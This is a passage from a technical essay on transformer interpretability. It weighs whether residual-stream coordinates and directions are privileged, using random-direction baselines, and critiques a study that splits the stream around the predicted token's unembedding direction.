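| The coordinate does no better than random directions | its number means nothing |
| It beats random directions, but not directions that carry as much of the stream | it matters because it is large |
| It beats both, but a nearby mixture does better still | the effect belongs to a direction near the axis |
| It beats all of these | training put the effect on this axis, in this model |

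Even the last result justifies using the coordinate only as a label for the direction in one set of weights. The axis isn't part of the function the model computes, since a rotated copy of the model would have the same effect along a different direction.

The second row is easy to overlook, because almost any outlier will show a larger effect than a typical random direction. McClendon and colleagues found this in a 51-million-parameter model. When they doubled the weights that write to the largest coordinate, further training pulled it back much more strongly than a random coordinate, as if the model regulated it specially. They then enlarged either that coordinate alone or the top sixteen together, raising the token's root-mean-square by the same amount. Training removed 73% of the excess for the single coordinate and 71% for the sixteen, but only about 20% for a small random coordinate.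 The response depended on the overall size of the vector, not on which coordinates they enlarged.

Judging by their average values, Llama-2's massive activations belong in the third row, because a mixture of coordinates 1415 and 2533 captures more of the large component than either coordinate alone. De Varda and colleagues' results fit the same row on a larger scale, because the best rotation did far better than the stored axes.

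Comparisons between directions need a baseline too, since a small cosine can still exceed chance. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) compares one direction in the stream with those of the attention sink and the massive activations. In one version, the cosines ranged from −0.23 to 0.01. Only 5% of random pairs had a cosine above 0.11 in absolute value, so −0.23 suggests that the directions are not entirely unrelated, though the paper seems right to treat them as distinct.

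Rotation doesn't change the model's function, so it can't reveal whether a feature comes from what the model learned or only from the text. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. When another language model tried to explain the resulting features and predict where they would be active, the median score was higher for the random transformer than for the trained one. Many of the random transformer's features responded to just one token, which makes them easy to explain. Human raters, however, preferred the trained model's features. So the fact that a direction or coordinate is easy to describe doesn't show that the model computes anything interesting with it.

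### A direction that changes with the prediction

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda argues that trained models have a different kind of privileged direction. It is the row of the unembedding matrix for the token the model is about to predict, so it changes from token to token. It also rotates with the model, so the claim is compatible with the rotation argument about axes.

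Guda splits the stream at each layer into four perpendicular parts:

- P is the component along the predicted token's unembedding vector.
- D lies in the few directions along which the rest varies most between prompts.
- S lies in the directions that vary most once P and D are gone.
- F is everything else, about 99% of the dimensions or more.

The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the main behavioral experiment, ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 story openings. At about 70% of each model's depth, Guda applied a fixed random rotation inside one part of the stream at every generated token. The rotation scrambles that part's directions but preserves its length. The control did the same in 12 random directions.

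| Scrambled part | First changed token, on average | Changed the kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| 12 random directions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

The kind of response changes when, for example, the model comments on the story instead of continuing it. Most outputs stayed coherent in all three cases.

D and S clearly differ, and the average delay was longer for S in all ten models. It is less clear that this difference is related to the prediction, because D and S are defined by how much they vary, and scrambling a part with more variation disturbs the stream more. Twelve random directions at a width of 4,096 typically hold only 0.3% of the squared length, so the control has the right number of dimensions but probably disturbs the stream much less. In a separate summary, Guda concedes that this control is not entirely clean and that all the behavioral tests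 used a single depth.

The predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, at 84 to 87 degrees, and Guda also takes this as a sign that models keep the prediction separate from their other computation. But at a width of 4,096, a random direction would be about 89 degrees from any given axis and about 87 degrees from a ten-dimensional subspace.

The region near the prediction also stayed narrow in wider models. For short questions, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the instruction-tuned models, whether the width was 2,880 or 8,192. (The effective dimension is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It is 10 for ten equal variances and close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest.) But those questions come in only 14 groups, and the differences between 14 group averages can span at most 13 dimensions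 in a model of any width. With open-ended prompts the effective dimension rose to 13.6, and Guda later found that it grows with the number of different items in the prompt set, so the narrowness may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

The best evidence for the prediction's role comes from a comparison with ordinary PCA. Guda measured how tightly the prompts' vectors cluster in D, S and F, and found that clustering weakens from D to F. Ordinary PCA, which splits the stream by variance without first removing P, reproduced 80% of this trend for the short questions but only 46% for a mixed set that included code, mathematics and several languages, so removing P evidently makes some difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of P, because the two methods also differ in how they form the parts. These figures also come from the final layer, where the predicted token's direction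 is closest to the main axes of variation, while the scrambling experiment was done at 70% depth.

Guda acknowledges not running the decisive control, which would repeat the analysis with P replaced by another token's unembedding vector or by a random direction. If either gave the same ordering, the results would describe the stream's main directions of variation rather than anything specific to the prediction.
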